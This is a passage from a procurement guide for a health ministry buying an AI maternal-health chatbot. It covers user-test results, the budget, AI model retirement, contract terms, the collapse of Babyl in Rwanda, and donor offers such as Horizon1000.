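Product A goes on to the user test with 120 women. Half of them use the product, while the rest rely on their usual sources, including the helpline. Each woman decides what to do in four short stories about a pregnancy, three of which contain a danger sign.

Women with the product choose same-day care in 146 of 180 danger-sign stories (81%), and women without it in 112 of 180 (62%), a difference of 19 percentage points. After adjusting for the tendency of one woman's three decisions to be alike, the interval is roughly 8 to 30 points, so product A passes. In the story without a danger sign, 9 of 60 women with the product and 7 of 60 without it choose an unnecessary visit. That gap could be due to chance, though a test of this size could easily miss a real increase.

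The ministry chooses product A but starts with silent running and a few clinics rather than the whole country, and it keeps its nurses. Product A missed two danger signs in 300, or 0.7%, and the true rate could be as high as 2.4%. At 15,000 questions a day, about 1,050 would be urgent, so the product might miss 7 emergencies a day, and possibly as many as 25.

### Budget, staff and timetable

| Work | Weeks | People | Cost |
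|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the need; grade 500 old replies | 1–4 | Programme manager, two doctors | $9,170 |
| Sign the failure criteria | 5 | Senior official | None |
| Collect and check 1,500 questions; write and mark 300 danger-sign messages | 3–10 | Midwife, 24 nurses, language reviewers | $6,915 |
| Run both products; grade 1,000 answers | 11–14 | Data clerk, three doctors | $19,165 |
| User test | 15–17 | Midwife, six health workers, 120 women | $5,000 |
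| Analyse, decide, negotiate | 18–22 | Programme manager, statistician, lawyer | $6,000 |
| Reserve of 10% | | | $4,625 |
| **Total** | **22** | | **$50,875** |

Grading is the largest cost. At the Rwandan fee of $9.17 per assessment, two doctors who each grade 500 answers cost $9,170 per product. The fourth row covers two products and $825 for the third doctor. The total excludes the three officials' salaries. If a doctor spends six minutes on each answer, 1,000 answers take 100 hours, or four weeks at 25 hours a week. The ministry can probably borrow the statistician from a university and the lawyer from another department.

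Five months is realistic. PATH's plan in Kenya ran from August to December, but it used the last two months for clinicians to write their own answers, a step this ministry does not need.

Whether $51,000 is a lot to spend on the test depends on the size of the purchase. If 200,000 women use product A, the test costs about a quarter of the first year's fees. If only 20,000 use it, the test costs two and a half times the first year's fees, and the ministry should share the work with a neighbour or drop the grading of old replies. It should not cut back on the danger-sign messages, which are the cheapest part of the test and the most directly linked to deaths.

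### Why the result expires

The test results apply to one version of product A and one edition of the national guideline. If the ministry changes its recommended drug for high blood pressure in pregnancy, some answers become wrong even though the product hasn't changed. The team can use the midwife's notes to find every question that depends on the changed page and ask it again.

A change of model is harder to deal with, and GPT-4o shows how quickly it can happen. The Penda trial of 2025 is still among the best evidence on clinical decision support in Africa. Agweyu and colleagues record that the tool used the "May 2025 release" of GPT-4o, and they call their results a "temporal benchmark rather than a fixed estimate of capability". OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, as it had announced in January (OpenAI, 2026). That did not affect products like Penda's, which use the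 model through OpenAI's API for developers, but OpenAI has been withdrawing GPT-4o from the API too. Its *Deprecations* page lists one version that ended on 17 February and another with a shutdown date of 23 October. OpenAI says the last two dated versions will stop working on 14 January 2027 and recommends a model called gpt-6-luna as the replacement.

A ministry that buys the Penda tool next year on the strength of the trial will therefore get a different model. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer versions to be better, and on average they probably will be, but the ministry still won't know how a new model handles local danger signs in the local language. The model used in the trial is also hard to identify, because none of the dated versions on OpenAI's lists comes from May 2025. A purchase record should contain the exact version name and the settings. Agweyu and colleagues do give the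 settings, such as a limit of 1,024 tokens per reply.

OpenAI announced the January shutdown on 14 October, only three months ahead. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster timetable. A user of OpenAI's developer forum complained that the shutdown came "without required notice". According to another thread on the forum, voice assistants in languages other than English got worse between two versions of a model. Forum posts are weak evidence, but a ministry should try to find this kind of fault before its users do.

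Other parts of a product expire on the same schedule. If a seller has fine-tuned an OpenAI model on local data, the fine-tuned version stops working when the original does. Whisper-1, a speech recognition model, shuts down in February 2027. GPT-5, one of the five automated graders in the Rwandan comparison, shuts down on 11 December 2026, so a ministry that had checked its grades against those of its own doctors would have to repeat the check with a new grader.

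### Contract terms

The team lists what could go wrong after the contract is signed and writes a term to cover each risk. The numbers are assumptions for the lawyer to adjust.

| Risk | Contract term |
|---|---|
| The seller changes the model | Version pinning: no change to the model, its settings, instructions, documents or filters without the ministry's written consent |
| The model's developer retires it | The seller passes on the notice within five days, pays for a retest, and switches only after a pass |
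| Faults go unnoticed | The ministry can read every message and reply, with the time, the product version and any handover to a nurse |
| A reply harms someone | The seller reports it within 24 hours, and the ministry can switch off automated answers at once |
| The seller uses women's messages for other purposes | The ministry controls the data; neither the seller nor its model supplier may train on them |
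| Nobody pays for harm | The seller pays for harm caused by a breach of contract and carries insurance for it |
| The price rises | A fixed price per woman for three years, including any free year |
| The seller fails or leaves | Monthly copies of all records, a plan to return to the nurse helpline, and 90 days of continued service |

**Version pinning and retests.** Product A's seller cannot promise to keep a model that belongs to another company, but it can promise not to switch models without a test, and to stop automated answers if the old model ends before the new one has passed. Three months' notice is just enough time for this. The seller needs about four weeks to adapt the product, the clerk one week to collect new answers, the doctors two weeks to grade 500 of them, and the nurses three weeks for silent running, for a total of about ten weeks out of thirteen. The contract should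 also rule out OpenAI's "preview" models, which OpenAI may retire with as little as two weeks' notice.

The retest uses the 500 questions that the clerk locked away, and the same limits apply. Grading costs $9,170. One retest uses up these questions, so the nurses have to collect new ones every year. OpenAI advises customers to send typical requests to both the old and the new model before they switch. The 300 danger-sign messages suit this well, since a midwife can mark one product's replies in an afternoon.

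A ministry can keep a model for longer in two ways. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity after a shutdown date, though a small ministry may not be able to afford it. A product built on an open model can stay on the same version for as long as someone runs it, an advantage that benchmark scores don't measure. The ministry would then have to decide for itself when an old model had become too poor to keep.

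**Logs.** The logs should record which version produced each reply. Even in the Penda trial, which had research staff and a safety board, a configuration error temporarily gave the tool to some clinicians in the comparison group. Agweyu and colleagues counted 45 violations of the trial's rules as a result. A ministry without logs might never learn of a mistake like that. The logs should be kept for at least two years on storage that the ministry controls, so that they are available for reviews of maternal deaths.

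**Incidents.** The contract can copy PAHO's incident scheme. A minor incident is an isolated error that a user corrected, and it requires a response within five working days. A moderate incident is a systematic error that affects a group of patients, and it requires a response within 48 hours. A critical incident, such as serious harm to a patient, requires an immediate response and suspension of the system. The ministry should change the scheme so that any missed danger sign counts as at least moderate. Under PAHO's wording, an emergency that the system missed but a nurse caught would count as minor, yet the next woman may have no nurse reading her message.

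PAHO also requires a root-cause analysis and formal approval before a suspended system can be used again. The contract should state that the seller receives no fees during a suspension, so that the seller has a reason to finish the analysis quickly.

**Liability and price.** A right to compensation is of little use if the seller has no money, and the company that developed the model is usually not a party to the contract. Requiring insurance helps, but a high minimum would exclude small local firms such as product A's seller. A reasonable compromise is to require modest insurance for ordinary faults and full liability for a deliberate breach, such as changing the model without telling the ministry. The main pricing risk is an offer like product B's, with a free first year, because the ministry will have little bargaining power when that year ends. The seller should have to state its prices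 for the second and third years before the first year starts.

### When the supplier fails

Rwanda lost a large digital health supplier in 2023 when Babyl, the Rwandan arm of the British company Babylon Health, collapsed. Babyl let patients consult nurses and doctors by phone and used chatbots to sort their complaints. The Rwanda Development Board's *Government of Rwanda, Babyl partner to provide digital healthcare to all Rwandans* (2020) announced the company's ten-year partnership with the government. According to *Digital Primary Health in Rwanda* (2026), Babyl reached 450 of the country's 510 primary health facilities and enrolled 2 million people, about half of whom had used the service.

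allAfrica reports that the New York Stock Exchange suspended trading in Babylon's shares at the end of June 2023, and that a rescue merger then fell through. *UK firm Babylon's woes impact Rwandan healthcare* (The EastAfrican, 2023) reports that the health minister met Babyl's managing director on 7 August to draw up a contingency plan. Later that month the managing director said that services were continuing without interruption. A former employee told allAfrica that services stopped around 7 September.

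The ministry had about a month between that meeting and the end of a service with more than 600 staff. If the contract had required Babyl to hand over a transition plan as soon as its parent lost its stock market listing, the ministry would have had about ten weeks. That is still short, but enough to copy records and tell patients where to go.

Commentators draw different lessons from the closure. ICTworks blames foreign ownership and writes that a fifth of the population lost access "overnight", but that figure counts everyone who had registered, and the clinics stayed open. *Digital Primary Health in Rwanda* puts more weight on faults in the service, such as dependence on donors, a lack of agents to help older patients, and a system that ran alongside the clinics instead of within them. Its 192 interviews ended in January 2023, months before the closure, so they cannot show why Babyl stopped.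 The timing of the closure fits the parent company's collapse much better.

The interviews are more useful for judging how hard it would be to replace such a service. Clinic staff could not see the records of Babyl's consultations even while it was running, so when it closed they presumably had little information about patients in the middle of treatment.

No contract can make a bankrupt company keep working, so the exit terms have to take effect before the end. For product A, the ministry asks for the following:

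- a monthly copy of all records, in a format that the clinics can open
- ownership of the WhatsApp number, so that women can go on writing to the same one
- a copy of the instructions, documents and filters, held by a third party, with the right to use them if the seller fails
- a warning within five days if the seller or its parent company misses a loan payment, seeks protection from creditors or loses its stock market listing
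- one day a year on which the nurses run the helpline without the product

The last item costs almost nothing and is the best check on the others. If six nurses can no longer cope on their own for a day, the ministry depends on the seller more than it intended and should hire more nurses before it enrolls more women.

### Offers that arrive without a tender

Many offers never go through a process like this one. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced Horizon1000, a $50 million programme that begins in Rwanda and aims to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics and their surrounding communities by 2028 (Adegoke, 2026, *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*). The tools are meant to help health workers with patient intake, triage, referrals and follow-up, and with medical information in local languages, according to GeekWire. The $50 million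 includes technology and technical support as well as cash.

The partners call the programme a "pilot" (Cullinan, 2026, *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions*). A pilot in 1,000 clinics is about twice the size of Rwanda's entire network of about 500 health centres. At that scale, a ministry should ask for the same evidence it would want before a national purchase.

Companies also make agreements directly with governments, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it signed a three-year memorandum with Rwanda covering health, education and the public sector. Its health goals include eliminating cervical cancer and reducing malaria and maternal deaths. *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*, published by Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, describes the memorandum as a framework for technical support, training and the use of AI. Under an agreement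 like this, a government's own developers may build the health tools. The government is then both seller and buyer, so a team other than the one that built the tools should run the test.

There will be more such offers. *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the foundation will spend at least $1 billion over two years on AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers. One example is a four-year, $25 million partnership with the phone company MTN, meant to reach 500,000 women in Nigeria by 2030. *Gates Foundation and MTN launch AI maternal health platform* (Gioino, 2026) describes the partnership as combining AI tools, phones and connectivity.

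A ministry can require the same tests here without a tender. The simplest way is a standing rule that no AI tool may advise patients or staff in a public clinic until the ministry has a test report on that version. Because the rule exists before any offer arrives, a donor has no reason to take it as a sign of distrust. The ministry can then attach the failure criteria and contract terms to the memorandum as an annex.

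Funding should not be an obstacle, since one per cent of the MTN partnership would be $250,000, nearly five times the budget in this example, and one per cent of Horizon1000 would be $500,000. The ministry should ask the donor to pay for the test but should choose the doctors itself. It should also test at least one rival product on the same 500 questions, which adds $9,170 for grading. Otherwise, the ministry can learn whether the donated tool is acceptable but not whether a better one was available.

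The main risk is that the donor takes its offer to a country with fewer requirements. A minister may fear losing the offer more than getting a bad product, particularly when other aid is shrinking. But the whole process takes 22 weeks and Horizon1000 runs to 2028, so there is time for it. Rwanda could move even faster, because the Rwanda Biomedical Centre already holds thousands of unpublished questions from the country's community health workers. It could test any tool on a few hundred of them before the tool reaches the first clinic.
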